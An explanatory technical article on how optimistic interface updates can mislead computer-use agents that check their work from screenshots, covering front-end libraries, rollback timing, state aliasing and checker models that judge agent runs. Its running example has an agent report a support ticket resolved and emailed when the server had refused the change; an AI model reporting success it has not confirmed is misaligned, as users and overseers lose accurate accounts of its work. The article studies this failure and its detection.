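# Optimistic user interfaces and computer-use agents that check their work on screen

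## Screen-reading agents and interfaces that show changes early

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by clicking and typing roughly as a person would, and it looks at the screen to see what happened. Many web and phone applications show a user's change immediately, before the server that stores the data has accepted it, and undo the change if the server rejects it. Developers call this an optimistic update. It makes software feel fast, and people rarely notice it, but an agent that checks its work by looking at the screen can mistake an unconfirmed change for a saved one.

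Suppose a company tells its agent to set support ticket 4127 to "Resolved" and email the customer. The agent opens the ticket, types a short reply, picks "Resolved" from a menu and clicks Submit, which should save the new status and send the reply together. The ticket's status badge turns green at once. The agent takes a screenshot, sees the green "Resolved" badge, and reports that it has resolved the ticket and emailed the customer. Ten seconds after the click, the server returns an error, perhaps because a mandatory field was empty, and the badge goes back to "Open". The ticket is still open and no email has gone out, but the agent has already stopped working and nobody is looking at the page.

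The agent wasn't careless by ordinary standards. It did check.

### The agent's loop

The model inside such an agent has no direct connection to the computer. A program around it, often called a harness, does the actual clicking. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an older version of the company's guide for developers, gives the plainest account of how the two work together:

1. The developer sends the model a task.
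2. The model returns a list of actions, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type.
3. The harness carries out the actions in order.
4. The harness captures the updated screen and sends the picture back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for actions.

OpenAI's current guide still describes this exchange for its screenshot-based tool. Anthropic's Claude models use the same cycle, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the "agent loop". A model that works from screenshots alone receives a series of still pictures of the application, with gaps in between.

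Claude often requests several actions in one batch, typically ending with a screenshot. For ticket 4127, a batch might contain the click on the reply box, the typing, the menu choice, the click on Submit and the screenshot. The harness has to answer every action, but only screenshots and zoomed-in crops need an image in the answer. For a click, the text "OK" is enough. That "OK" shows that the harness delivered the click, but not what the help desk's server did afterwards. The status "completed" in OpenAI's format can mislead developers in a similar way, because it means that the model has finished writing the call, which the harness still has to execute.

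Batching actions saves time, but the agent checks the screen less often. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that if an early action in a batch misses its target, the later ones run on outdated assumptions, and the agent can drift without seeing the actual state. Anthropic recommends batches for self-contained work, such as filling several fields of a form, and advises against them where a failed step would require a new plan.

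In Anthropic's sample code, the loop ends when Claude replies without requesting a tool, and a comment in the code describes this as the task being complete. The loop also has a cap on the number of rounds, ten by default. Unless the developer adds a separate check, the judgment that the work is finished depends on how the model interpreted its last observation.

OpenAI recommends taking a new screenshot after each short group of actions so that the model can see whether they worked. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests a prompt telling it to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what it shows and whether the step succeeded, and move on only after confirming success. These checks help catch a click that missed the button or a menu that never opened. On ticket 4127, however, the agent could follow the prompt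 exactly and still wrongly conclude that the step had succeeded, because the screenshot shows the expected outcome.

OpenAI also tells developers to "check the saved result before reporting success", which is closer to what the ticket needs. Its own samples differ in what they check. In one, the agent makes a visitor badge, and the script then reads the line "Badge ready: Mira" from the page. The page itself wrote that line when the agent clicked the button, and the demonstration has no server, so there is nothing else to check. In another sample, among OpenAI's recipes for setting up environments, the agent types a note into a text editor and saves it, and the script reads the saved file independently of the screen. A check like the one on the badge would have passed for ticket 4127, while a check of the help desk's stored record, like the one on the file, would have found the ticket still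 open.

Some agents can use more than screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude the page's text and its accessibility tree, a structured description of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers also provide to screen readers for blind users. Developers can also let Claude run JavaScript in the page or list its network requests. OpenAI recommends that agents using its GPT-6 Astra model write and run short scripts, which can inspect the page as well as take screenshots. With these tools, an agent can read a small badge's label without relying on an image. But the page's text and accessibility tree describe the same page that the screenshot shows, so during those ten seconds the badge would normally read "Resolved" there too. The list of network requests provides different evidence because it includes the status of the server's response.

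### Front end, server and the state in between

The ticket page is a front end, the part of an application that runs on the user's device and draws the screen. The ticket is stored in a database behind the company's server. MDN's *Overview of HTTP* explains that in HTTP, the protocol underlying the web, the client, usually a browser, sends requests and the server answers with responses. When the agent clicks Submit, the front end sends a request to resolve ticket 4127 and email the reply. The server examines the request, records or refuses the change, and sends a response with the outcome. Packt's *Considering optimistic UI*, a text for web developers, points out that no one can be sure the change succeeded until the database has it and the server has confirmed it.

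The front end has to display something while it waits for the server, and one option is a busy indicator such as a spinner. *Pending and Optimistic UI*, a guide from the makers of the web framework Remix, recommends this when the application cannot predict the outcome and must wait for the server. The other option is an **optimistic update**, which displays the change before the server answers, on the assumption that it will succeed.

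In the ticket example, the green badge is **provisional state**, which is what the screen shows while the server has not yet accepted the change. **Confirmed state** is what the server has durably accepted and would return in response to a new request. A colleague who opened ticket 4127 on another computer during those ten seconds would have seen "Open", because the confirmed state never changed. **Settlement** is the moment when the front end receives the outcome of its request and keeps or withdraws the change. Here it came ten seconds after the click, and the result was a **rollback**, a return to the earlier value after a failed request. A rollback is silent if the user is not notified.

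The documentation for *useOptimistic*, a function in the popular front-end library React, says that the screen shows the optimistic value only while the action is in progress. If the action fails, the screen typically returns to what it showed before, with no error message unless the developer writes extra code to catch the error and display one. The final value can also be neither the old one nor the optimistic one. In React's example, the front end displays "b" while it waits, and if the server returns "c", the screen ends up showing "c". A help desk could likewise accept the agent's request but put the ticket in "Awaiting review", a status the agent didn't choose.

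A well-built application can keep provisional and confirmed data quite separate internally. *Making Direct Messages Reliable and Fast* (Crush, 2019) describes how Instagram's messaging apps guess the result of a successful request and apply it to the screen before they make the request. The apps store these guesses separately from the data that the server has confirmed, and merge the two only when they draw the screen. This is good engineering, but it's awkward for an agent or anyone else who works from screenshots, because the merged screen doesn't show which data is confirmed.

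### Why developers show changes early

Interfaces show changes early mainly to hide delay. A round trip to a server takes perhaps 50 milliseconds at best and often more than 100, according to Simon Hearne's *Optimistic UI Patterns for Improved Perceived Performance*. Crush estimates that a request from a phone easily takes a second or two, even in good network conditions. People perceive a response as instant only if it comes within about a tenth of a second. *True Lies Of Optimistic User Interfaces* (Mishunov, 2016) traces this threshold to research from 1968. When Mishunov timed Facebook's "like" button, the server took a little over a second to answer, but users felt no wait because the button had already changed color.

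The pattern also depends on requests nearly always succeeding. Mishunov assumes that 97 to 99% do, based on his judgment of what a stable service should achieve, but he gives no measurements. A 1 to 3% failure rate hardly matters to someone pressing one button, but the risk adds up over a long task. If an agent makes ten such changes and the server independently refuses each with a probability of 1 to 3%, the chance that at least one fails is between about 10% and 26%.

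Mishunov argues that people keep attending to what they clicked for about two seconds, so they experience a reversal within that time as part of the same interaction. His example of a tolerable rollback is Twitter's "like" button, which lit up when he clicked it offline and then quietly returned to its former state. He thinks an error message would be excessive for a failed "like" but reasonable for a large form. He would also limit optimistic updates to simple controls whose server responds within two seconds.

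Under those rules, the help desk should not have treated ticket 4127 optimistically, because the change involved a ten-second wait and an email to a customer. Some real products do go beyond those rules. Uber's engineers designed their driver app to let drivers complete several steps in a row offline, with each step displayed optimistically. They then had to handle cases where the app had wrongly entered an optimistic state and had to return to an earlier one.

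A user may leave before learning that a request failed. Mishunov isn't very worried about this, because few requests fail and few people close the tab within two seconds. Mixmax (2019), an engineering team writing about its own use of the pattern, also mentions users who close the browser "assuming success", and argues against basing general practice on such edge cases. Developers should ask how often the action fails and how much the optimistic display improves the experience when it succeeds.

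This seems right for human users, but it carries over badly to agents. An agent sees the page only when it requests a screenshot, and it has every reason to stop once a screenshot shows what the task asked for. Agents therefore normally leave early, which people rarely do. The usual short pauses don't help much. A helper function in Anthropic's documentation waits half a second after a click so that the interface can update, and the "wait" action in OpenAI's sample code lasts two seconds. Both pauses give a page time to redraw, but they would end long before the refusal of ticket 4127 arrived.

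### Three meanings of "done"

"Done" can mean that the screen shows the change, that the server has accepted it, or that the final effect has happened, in this case that the email has reached the customer. When the agent reported that it was done with ticket 4127, only the first was true, and the agent had evidence only about the screen.

Sometimes a page shows more than one of these answers at once. When Mishunov clicked "like" on Twitter, the button changed color immediately, but the counter beside it changed only after the server confirmed the click. A careful observer could have read the color as provisional and the number as confirmed. Facebook changed both immediately, so a screenshot taken before the server responded looked just like one taken after. An agent can't tell from the screenshot alone which convention a site follows.

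The screen can also show that a change failed when it actually succeeded. For example, the server may save the status and send the email, but its response to the agent's request may get lost on the way back. The front end may then treat the request as failed and return the badge to "Open". An agent that trusts the badge and submits the form again could send the customer the same email twice.

Even after the server accepts an action, the action may not have its intended effect. A ticket is resolved once the help desk's server has durably recorded it as "Resolved", but an emailed reply can bounce because of a mistyped address or land in a spam folder after the server has accepted it and passed it to a mail system. The screen and the database would then both show the ticket as "Resolved" with a reply sent, although the customer had heard nothing.

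## How a front end shows a change early and takes it back

The badge on ticket 4127 turned green because the help desk's front end changed its own copy of the ticket before it contacted the server. Developers often use a library for this, such as the popular TanStack Query, which fetches data from the server and keeps a copy, called the cache, in the browser's memory. Its optimistic updates follow a fixed order of steps.

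### One update, step by step

TanStack's *Optimistic Updates* gives sample code for a to-do list. Applied to the ticket and simplified, the steps look like this:

```
when someone clicks Submit:
    cancel any read of ticket 4127 that is under way
    old = cache["ticket 4127"]
    cache["ticket 4127"].status = "Resolved"    // badge turns green

    send the change to the server and wait for the outcome
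    if it failed:
        cache["ticket 4127"] = old              // badge returns to "Open"

    whether it failed or succeeded:
        read ticket 4127 from the server again
```

The first step, canceling any read in progress, prevents a flicker. If the page had started to refresh the ticket just before the click, the server would return the old status, "Open", after the badge had turned green, and the page would overwrite the badge. TkDodo, a maintainer of the library, calls this a "window of inconsistency" in *Concurrent Optimistic Updates in React Query*. It most often happens when a user returns to a browser window, because TanStack Query refreshes data at that moment. However, canceling the read also discards recent data from the server.

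The front end then saves the old value and writes the new one to the cache. Every part of the page that uses this cache entry changes with it, so TanStack recommends this method when an update has to appear in several places. An agent that checks both the ticket's badge and its row in a list may therefore read the same provisional value twice.

All of this happens before the request goes out. According to TanStack's reference page for *useMutation*, the function that handles writes, the library starts the request only after the preparatory step finishes. So a green badge doesn't show that the front end has even contacted the server.

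To write the new value, the front end also has to predict what the server will do, which is easy for a switch with two positions. TkDodo gives the harder example of a filtered list. If an edit moves an item out of the category on display, the front end has to remove the item from the list, and it has to handle every other filter the same way. He points out that GitHub's list view gets this wrong when a user removes the label the list is filtered by. A help desk with the same flaw would keep ticket 4127 in its list of open tickets after the server had resolved it, and an agent that checked the list would wrongly conclude that the change had failed.

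If the request fails, the front end restores the old value. TanStack's sample does this without showing the user a message. The final read happens after both success and failure, so it also corrects the screen when the server sets an unexpected status, such as "Awaiting review".

TanStack says the final read is usually enough to undo a failed update. The saved copy is for cases where the same server problem also blocks the read. TkDodo leaves the restoring step out of his example and says developers can get by without it. That's mostly true, but on a page built this way, an outage could leave the green badge in place because both the write and the read that should have corrected the badge would fail.

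### A temporary layer instead of a saved copy

React's *useOptimistic* shows a temporary value in place of the real one and leaves the real one unchanged, so it needs no saved copy to undo the change. TanStack has a similar option that displays the new item directly from the pending request and stops displaying it when the request ends.

The layered method copes better with changes by other people. Suppose the agent creates a ticket, and a colleague's new ticket reaches the page while the agent's request is still pending. React can layer the agent's provisional ticket on top of the updated list. If the server then refuses the agent's ticket, the colleague's stays. Under the saved-copy method, the front end would restore the list saved before either ticket appeared, and the colleague's would vanish until the final read brought it back.

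But the temporary value disappears after a success too, so the page must update the real value before then. If the developer forgot that update, the badge would return to "Open" although the server had resolved the ticket, which would look the same on screen as a silent rollback.

### Optimistic updates in a checkout

Adobe Commerce, a platform for online shops, uses optimistic updates in its checkout, where a wrong display can cost someone money. According to Adobe's *Error handling*, the checkout sends a shopper's change to the server and updates the screen immediately. If the server returns an error, the checkout goes back to the previous state "when possible" and shows an error message, such as an alert within the page. Merchants can add their own error messages, so two shops with the same checkout may report the same failure differently.

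The checkout restores the earlier choice only "when possible." Suppose a shopper switches from standard to express delivery, the server refuses, and the checkout can't undo the change on the page. The shopper would see express delivery on an order that the server still has as standard. Adobe warns that inconsistencies between the page and the server could lead to incorrect orders, and tells developers to resolve errors promptly and inform users clearly.

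Mishunov recommended optimistic updates for "like" buttons, but some pages also use them for much more important actions. An agent therefore can't assume that a page will wait for the server before showing the result of such an action.

### The timeline of ticket 4127

The table below shows the ticket from the click to the end of the update. The refusal after ten seconds comes from the original example, and the other times are plausible values.

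| Seconds after the click | On screen | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The badge changes to "Resolved" | "Open"; no request has arrived |
| 0.1 | "Resolved" | "Open"; the request arrives |
| 0.5 | "Resolved"; the harness takes a screenshot | "Open" |
| 4 | "Resolved"; the agent reports success | "Open" |
| 10 | The refusal arrives and the badge returns to "Open" | "Open"; no email has gone out |
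| 10.2 | The final read confirms "Open" | "Open" |

The agent would have had to wait another nine and a half seconds before taking its screenshot to see the refusal.

### How late a rollback can come

Ten seconds is not the limit. TanStack Query does not retry failed writes by default, but developers can tell it to. Suppose the help desk's developer allows two retries and gives up on each attempt after 10 seconds without an answer. TanStack's *Query Retries* gives the default pauses between attempts: 1 second before the first retry, then twice as long each time, up to 30 seconds. If the server never answers, the update proceeds like this:

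- 0 to 10 seconds: first attempt
- 10 to 11 seconds: pause
- 11 to 21 seconds: second attempt
- 21 to 23 seconds: pause
- 23 to 33 seconds: third attempt

The restoring step runs only after the last attempt has failed, so the badge can stay green for 33 seconds. With a timeout of *T* seconds, *n* attempts can take up to *nT* + 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 seconds, as long as no pause reaches the 30-second cap. TanStack's own example of a write that can survive an interruption allows three retries, which can take up to 47 seconds with the same timeout.

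The wait is even longer if the connection drops between attempts, because TanStack Query pauses the retries until the connection returns. It also pauses some retries of reads while the browser tab is inactive. If a help desk's writes behave the same way, an agent that switches tabs could delay the outcome without knowing it.

A timeout, like a lost response, leaves it unclear whether the server acted. The badge returns to "Open" even though any of the three requests may have resolved the ticket and sent the email.

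### Where the screen and the server can differ

A late refusal is only one way for the display to be wrong. The table compares seven, using the ticket wherever it fits.

| What happens | On screen | On the server | How long they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server refuses and the page reports it | "Resolved", then "Open" with an error message | "Open" | Until the refusal arrives, 10 seconds for ticket 4127 |
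| The server refuses and the page says nothing | "Resolved", then "Open" | "Open" | Until the refusal arrives |
| The front end's code swallows the error | "Resolved" | "Open" | Until the page reads the ticket again |
| The server reports success but stores nothing | "Resolved" | "Open" | Until the page reads the stored ticket |
| The write waits for a connection | "Resolved" | "Open"; no request has arrived | Until the connection returns and the server answers, with no upper limit |
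| The mail service holds a message back | "Message sent" | The message, not yet sent | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail |
| Overlapping edits finish out of order | The status chosen last, or an earlier one | The result of whichever edit the server applied last | Until a read that follows the last edit |

### Refusals with and without a message

React's documentation includes a small demo of a rollback with an error message. The page lists three items, and the server always refuses to delete the one named "Deploy to production". About a second after the user tries to delete it, the item reappears and the page shows the message "Cannot delete. Permission denied."

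When a write fails, TanStack Query by default only records the error in a property, which the page may or may not display. If the developer never displays it, the rollback is silent, probably without the developer intending it.

An error message can also fail to appear on a page that normally shows one. Developers can attach the code that shows the message to an individual call, but TanStack runs that code only for the latest call, and only while the part of the page that made the call is still on screen. If an agent quickly resolves three tickets from one list and the server refuses the first, the message for that ticket never appears, because two later calls have followed. The message is also lost if the agent opens another page before the refusal arrives. A person who makes one change and watches the result would see the message, so the developer may never notice the problem.

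Developers can avoid this by attaching the code to the write's general definition, in which case it runs for every call.

### Errors that never reach the page

A front end can't undo a failed change if its code doesn't detect the failure. Developers often make this mistake with *fetch*, JavaScript's built-in function for sending requests. It reports an error when no response arrives, but it treats a refusal from the server as an ordinary response, so the developer has to check the response's status to detect a refusal.

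One example in TanStack's *Mutations* passes the result of *fetch* straight to the library without that check. The example deals with a quirk of older React versions and isn't meant as advice on handling errors, but a front end using it unchanged would count a refusal as a success and never restore the old value.

The badge's next state depends on whether the page reads the ticket again. With TanStack's final read, the badge would return to "Open" a moment after the response, without a message. Without that read, it would stay green until something else caused a refresh. On some pages, returning to the browser window could be enough, while on others the ticket would look resolved for as long as the page stayed open.

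Sometimes the mistake is on the server, which fails to make a change but sends the front end no error. Suppose the agent's account is allowed to reply to tickets but not resolve them. A badly written server might save the reply, ignore the new status and still return a success response. Another server might queue each change, return a success response immediately and fail to apply the change later.

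Reading the ticket after the response would expose the ignored status. This works less well when the change is queued, because the ticket would still read "Open" whether the change was about to succeed or fail. The badge would then flicker even for changes that later succeed, which gives developers a reason to leave the read out.

Some front ends copy the server's response into the cache without reading the record again. In TanStack's example of a saved write, the item in the response replaces the provisional one. This works well if the server builds its response from the stored record, but if the server only repeats what it received, the badge stays green even if the change was never stored.

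### Writes that wait for a connection

By default, TanStack Query doesn't send writes while the device is offline, according to TanStack's *Network Mode*. The preparatory step still runs, since it comes before the request. The badge on ticket 4127 would turn green while the request waited in the browser and the server had not yet received it. When the connection returns, the library sends the waiting writes in their original order. Developers can make these writes survive a reload with extra code.

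Two other settings handle the same outage differently. One sends the request regardless of connection status, so it fails and the usual rollback follows. The other tries the request once and then pauses. A user can't tell from the screen which setting the developer chose.

A paused write can also go unreported. Tremendous, a company that handles gift cards and other payouts, found that its code for reporting offline errors never ran for paused writes, because that code was part of the request and no request had started. The company added a separate report for every write that pauses.

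When an app writes data to Firestore, Google's database for web and phone apps, the code that redraws the app's screen receives the new data before Firestore sends anything to the server. Google Cloud's *Get real-time updates* calls this "latency compensation". An instructor in a Frontend Masters course on Firebase, the family of products that includes Firestore, explains that the code receives the data before the server has confirmed that the write was allowed.

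When an app using Firestore adds a document offline, later reads within the app include the document as if the server had already created it, according to comments in a copy of Firestore's web library on esm.sh, a JavaScript package site. According to the same comments, developers shouldn't make the app wait for the server's confirmation, which may take a long time. This is sensible for someone taking notes on a train, but an agent could create a record and find it by searching in the same app before the record has reached the server.

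Firestore marks records that have unconfirmed changes, but by default it doesn't notify the app when only this mark changes. The screen updates when the user makes an edit, and if the server accepts the edit unchanged, nothing on the screen needs to change again.

A long wait can also undo other people's work. Google Cloud's *Enable offline data* says that when several changes affect the same record, the last write wins. Suppose an agent resolves ticket 4127 on a disconnected phone in the morning, and a colleague escalates it to a specialist at noon. When the phone reconnects in the afternoon, the agent's old change could overwrite the colleague's. Android and Apple apps keep Firestore data on the device by default, but web developers have to turn this on.

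If a computer-use agent's model runs in a data center, losing the connection completely would usually stop the agent, because no screenshots could reach the model. A partial outage is more worrying, because the agent still works but the application is cut off. For example, a firewall might block the application's server, or the agent might be operating a virtual phone in airplane mode.

### Messages that the server holds back

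Gmail shows a provisional result for a different reason, which is to let the user cancel a message. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, the page displays "Message sent" and an option to undo after the user clicks Send. The user can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The default is five seconds, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

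Gmail shows "Message sent" during this period, but it hasn't sent the message yet. When Google introduced the feature, Leggett (2009) explained in *New in Labs* that it can't pull back an email that is already gone and "just holds your message".

An agent that stops working at this point is fairly safe. Leggett wrote that Gmail would still send the message if the user closed the browser or it crashed. By contrast, a write that waits in the browser's memory may disappear when the page closes.

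An agent that checks too early can wrongly conclude that an action failed. With access to the recipient's mailbox, it might look there after ten seconds, find nothing and send the email again, although Gmail was going to deliver the first copy after 30 seconds. Here the screen correctly shows what will probably happen, and an otherwise good check misleads the agent.

### Edits that finish out of order

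TanStack Query normally runs writes in parallel, so they can finish out of order. Suppose an agent sets ticket 4127 to "On hold" by mistake and corrects it to "Resolved" a moment later. If the server handles the correction first, the ticket ends up "On hold" on the server, but the badge shows "Resolved" until the page fetches the ticket again.

Rollbacks can make this worse. The first edit saves "Open" as the value to restore, and the second saves "On hold", which is still provisional. If the server rejects both edits in order, the badge returns to "Open" and then to "On hold", a status that the agent had already corrected and the server never accepted. *Manual Cache Updates*, a page in the Redux Toolkit documentation, warns that overlapping requests can cause such conflicts and says that reading the data from the server again is often simpler and safer than undoing each change.

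Reading again at the wrong time can briefly undo a newer change on screen. Say the server accepts "On hold", and the page reads the ticket while the request for "Resolved" is still on its way. The badge goes back to "On hold", even though the correction is about to succeed. TkDodo recommends skipping this read if another write is still running, since the last write to finish will trigger a read anyway. He calls the problem an edge case that might not show up for weeks. That's probably right for people, but an agent that makes several edits in one batch could run into it more often.

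Developers can also set TanStack Query to run related writes one at a time. This keeps the writes in order, but each edit appears on screen while its write is queued. With the retry settings from earlier, three quick edits could take up to 99 seconds to settle, and the badge would show the last one for almost all of that time.

Even a read after the last edit can return an old value. *Optimistic updates to ApolloCache are being overwritten by stale data*, a developer's post on the forum of Apollo, another data library, describes an application that writes to one database and reads from another, which lags by up to about seven seconds. If a user refreshes the data during that time, the old value replaces the new one on screen, although the application has already saved the change. An agent that mistook this for a rollback might make the same change twice.

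## Why a screenshot after the action can mislead

The agent on ticket 4127 read its screenshot correctly. A sharper image or a better vision model would not have helped, because the page would have looked the same whether or not the server was about to accept the change.

The refusal came after that agent had stopped, but an agent that keeps working can also miss evidence of a failure, such as an error message that appears and fades between two screenshots. Taking screenshots more often helps the agent catch such messages, but doesn't help while a change that will be refused looks the same as one that will succeed.

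### Two tickets that look the same

Suppose the agent opens ticket 4127 in two copies of the help desk, types the same reply in each and clicks Submit. One server will accept the change, and the other will refuse it because the agent's account isn't allowed to resolve tickets. For ten seconds after the click, both pages have the same green badge, text and accessibility tree.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) formalizes this kind of problem as **state aliasing**. It covers world models, which here means AI models that predict the next screen after a given action so that an agent can plan without trying everything out. Most of them receive only the current screen and the proposed action. If an agent moves a file and then goes on to something else, the current screen no longer shows the move, so the world model may later predict the destination folder without the file in it.

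The definition compares two histories, where a history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. State aliasing occurs when:

```
screen at the end of history A = screen at the end of history B

but for at least one action a:
P(next screen | history A, a) ≠ P(next screen | history B, a)
```

The paper's benchmark, StateAliasBench, tests for this with what it calls strict pairs. Each pair consists of two real runs of an Android app that meet four conditions:

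- The current screen is the same in both runs.
- The next action is the same.
- Some hidden state differs.
- The correct result of the action differs.

For example, one run could copy a street address and the other a phone number, and both could then return to the same empty text field and paste. The benchmark has 800 such pairs, built from 25 templates. They cover the clipboard, files and other objects that an earlier step created or moved, the order of items in a collection, and timers. The researchers read the hidden state from the Android environment rather than from the screen.

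The researchers tested two world models on pairs of cases with the same screen and action but different outcomes. A pair counted only if both predictions were correct. Given only the screen and the action, both models got 0% of the pairs right, because a model that receives the same input twice has to make the same prediction twice. With the full history added, the models got about half of the clipboard pairs right, but no more than 14% of any other kind. The researchers then trained a small model to work out the hidden state from the history and pass it to the world models, which raised the average to about 80%.

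The two help desks meet all four of StateAliasBench's conditions for a strict pair if the next action is to wait ten seconds. The screen and the action are the same, but the server's upcoming decision and the badge at the end of the wait differ. StateAliasBench itself doesn't test agents, and none of its pairs involves an optimistic update.

The help desks are a harder case than StateAliasBench in one respect. In StateAliasBench, the missing information is in the agent's history, because the agent itself copied the text or moved the file. At the two help desks, the agent's histories are also identical, so the paper's definition, which compares histories that lead to different predictions, doesn't strictly cover them. The older reinforcement learning term "perceptual aliasing" fits better. It refers to different states of the world that produce the same immediate observation. Better memory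 helped the world models a lot, but it would do little here because the difference exists only on the server.

Memory can help a little, since an agent that remembers leaving a mandatory field empty has reason to expect the server to reject its submission. But this would be a guess about the server's rules, and the agent could make it just as well without the screenshot.

Unlike a world model, an agent can act to tell the two help desks apart. Waiting long enough, for example, would reveal the difference, but taking another screenshot straight away would not. On pages that have a "Saving" sign, the sign would show the agent that the change is still pending, but not whether it will succeed.

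The same limit applies beyond help desks. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for tracking an agent's progress through a task, gives the example of a booking screen that shows a new travel date but doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund.

### What the green badge does to the odds

Suppose the server refuses 2% of changes, which is within the range that Mishunov assumed for a stable service. The badge turns green immediately in every case, and the agent takes its screenshot before any refusal can arrive. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the server will refuse a change whose badge is green:

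```
P(refused | green) = P(green | refused) × P(refused) / P(green)
                   = 1 × 0.02 / (1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98)
                   = 0.02
```

The agent's screenshot leaves the chance of failure at 2%, because the screen would show green whether or not the action succeeded. Ten more screenshots within the same few seconds would not change that.

The screenshot is still useful. If 5% of the agent's clicks miss the Submit button and leave the badge at "Open", then before the agent looks, the chance that the ticket won't be resolved is 5% plus 2% of the remaining 95%, or 6.9%. A green badge rules out a missed click and lowers that chance to 2%. The check catches every missed click, which is the kind of error it was designed for, and that is probably why developers think so highly of it.

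The failures that remain after checking a screenshot taken right after the action are all server refusals, which the screenshot can't catch. Their share of all failures grows as agents get better at clicking. With a 5% miss rate, refusals account for a little over a quarter of all failures. If the miss rate falls to 0.1%, they account for about 95%. Taking more of these screenshots at that point would only help detect missed clicks, which have almost disappeared.

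A 2% risk per ticket adds up over a long task. If the agent resolves 50 tickets and the server refuses each one independently, the chance that it refuses at least one is:

```
1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64
```

So an agent that sees 50 green badges and reports 50 resolved tickets without checking them again would be wrong about 64% of the time. On average, one ticket in each batch would still be open.

Real server refusals are unlikely to be independent. An expired login or an outage might cause twenty refusals in a row, followed by none for a week. At the same average rate, fewer batches would contain a loss, but those that did would contain many. The rate could also be higher for an agent that uses a restricted account or fills in forms in ways the developer never tried.

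### Checkers that look at the same page

A **shared error**, which engineers call a common-mode error, is a fault that affects both an action and the check on it, so the check passes even though the action failed. On ticket 4127, the fault is in the front end's copy of the ticket. The agent's click changed that copy, and the agent then relied on the same copy to check its work.

Whether it helps to have a second model check the first one's work depends on what the second model looks at. If 2% of changes fail and an independent checker misses one failure in ten, only 0.2% of changes fail unnoticed. If the checker relies on the same green badge, it misses every failure and the figure stays at 2%. A second model looking at the same page can still catch an agent's misreading of it, but can't tell when the page shows a change that the server hasn't saved.

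Researchers have built several checkers that judge whether an agent's action succeeded. One of them, *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026), is a model trained to compare the screenshots from before and after each action. It processes both screenshots with the same image encoder, subtracts one set of features from the other, and gives the most weight to the areas that changed most. It then combines the result with the action and the task to estimate whether the action succeeded and to label the outcome as success, no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps, VisCritic reached an F1 score of 85.2%, a measure that combines how many of its "success" verdicts were right with how many real successes it found. Two checkers that reason in text scored about 70%.

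None of the five labels means "shown but not saved", and the training data would make such a label hard to learn. Qian took the positive examples from successful runs. Qian made some of the negative examples by pairing screenshots with the wrong action, swapping in a screenshot from another run, or choosing pairs in which almost nothing had changed. The rest came from failed runs, starting at the estimated point where each run diverged from the most similar successful one. If a run failed only because the server silently rejected a change, its screenshots could match those of a successful run to the end, and there would be no point of divergence to find.

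On ticket 4127, VisCritic would compare a gray "Open" badge with a green "Resolved" one, right after a click on Submit. This change looks almost exactly like a successful action, so VisCritic could wrongly label the click a success. It could also make the opposite mistake on a page that shows nothing until the server answers. A screenshot taken too early would suggest that the click had no effect, and an agent that relied on the label might submit the reply twice.

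Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, improved a different kind of checker. Their agents have three parts: one plans, one acts, and one, the reflector, judges whether each action worked. The usual reflector looks at the screenshots from before and after the action and gives a verdict in one go. Ma and colleagues split its work into steps:

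1. Ordinary software compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the areas that changed.
2. A model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock moving on a minute. It knows where the agent clicked, but not what the click was for.
3. The model then learns the purpose of the action and judges from the description and the screenshots whether it succeeded.

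Hiding the purpose at first helps because a model that knows what should have happened tends to see it, whether or not it did. Revealing the purpose from the start lowered task success by 1.4 percentage points. The new method raised the reflector's accuracy from 80.4% to 87.5% in one set of runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The new reflector's mistakes caused 27 of 199 failed runs, compared with 61 of 223 for the old one.

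The researchers' prompt for the last step calls the description of the visual changes the "ABSOLUTE GROUND TRUTH" and tells the model to trust it if there is a conflict. This makes sense because the model might otherwise report what it expected instead of what is on the screen. But the description is only true of the screen. For ticket 4127, it would state that the badge changed from "Open" to "Resolved", and the reflector would have no reason to doubt that the ticket had been resolved. The same prompt allows the model to assume success in rare cases where a correct click changes nothing visible, such as choosing a color before drawing.

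Both methods are useful because they catch real mistakes, which are probably much more common than late refusals on the benchmarks the researchers used. Neither paper claims that its method checks what a server has stored. A developer who adds such a checker and sees it catch more errors may wrongly conclude that the agent's "done" now means the change is in the database.

### Judges of whole runs

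Other checkers judge the entire run after the agent has finished. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft, the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones closely, and decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

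The researchers compared it with two earlier judges, WebJudge and the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge. The table shows each judge's false-positive rate, the share of runs it classified as successful among those human labelers had marked as failures.

| Judge | Underlying model | Microsoft's own set of 140 runs | Set of 106 runs labeled through Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
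| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% |

The Universal Verifier is clearly the least likely of the three to accept a failed run, even when they all use the same model. But it also rejected just under a third of the runs that the labelers had accepted.

Because of how the researchers obtained the human labels, the 1% is not the chance that a failed change goes undetected. Microsoft's experts labeled the 140 runs. For the other 106, outside annotators hired through the browser company Browserbase first worked without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. They saw the task, the criteria without scores, and a record of the run's screenshots and actions, which ends with the last screenshot.

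So if a page undid a change after the last screenshot, these annotators could not have seen it. They would have marked the run as a success, and so would the Universal Verifier. The comparison would count this as agreement and the false-positive rate would not change, because the human labels used to measure the verifier would contain the same error as the agent's own check.

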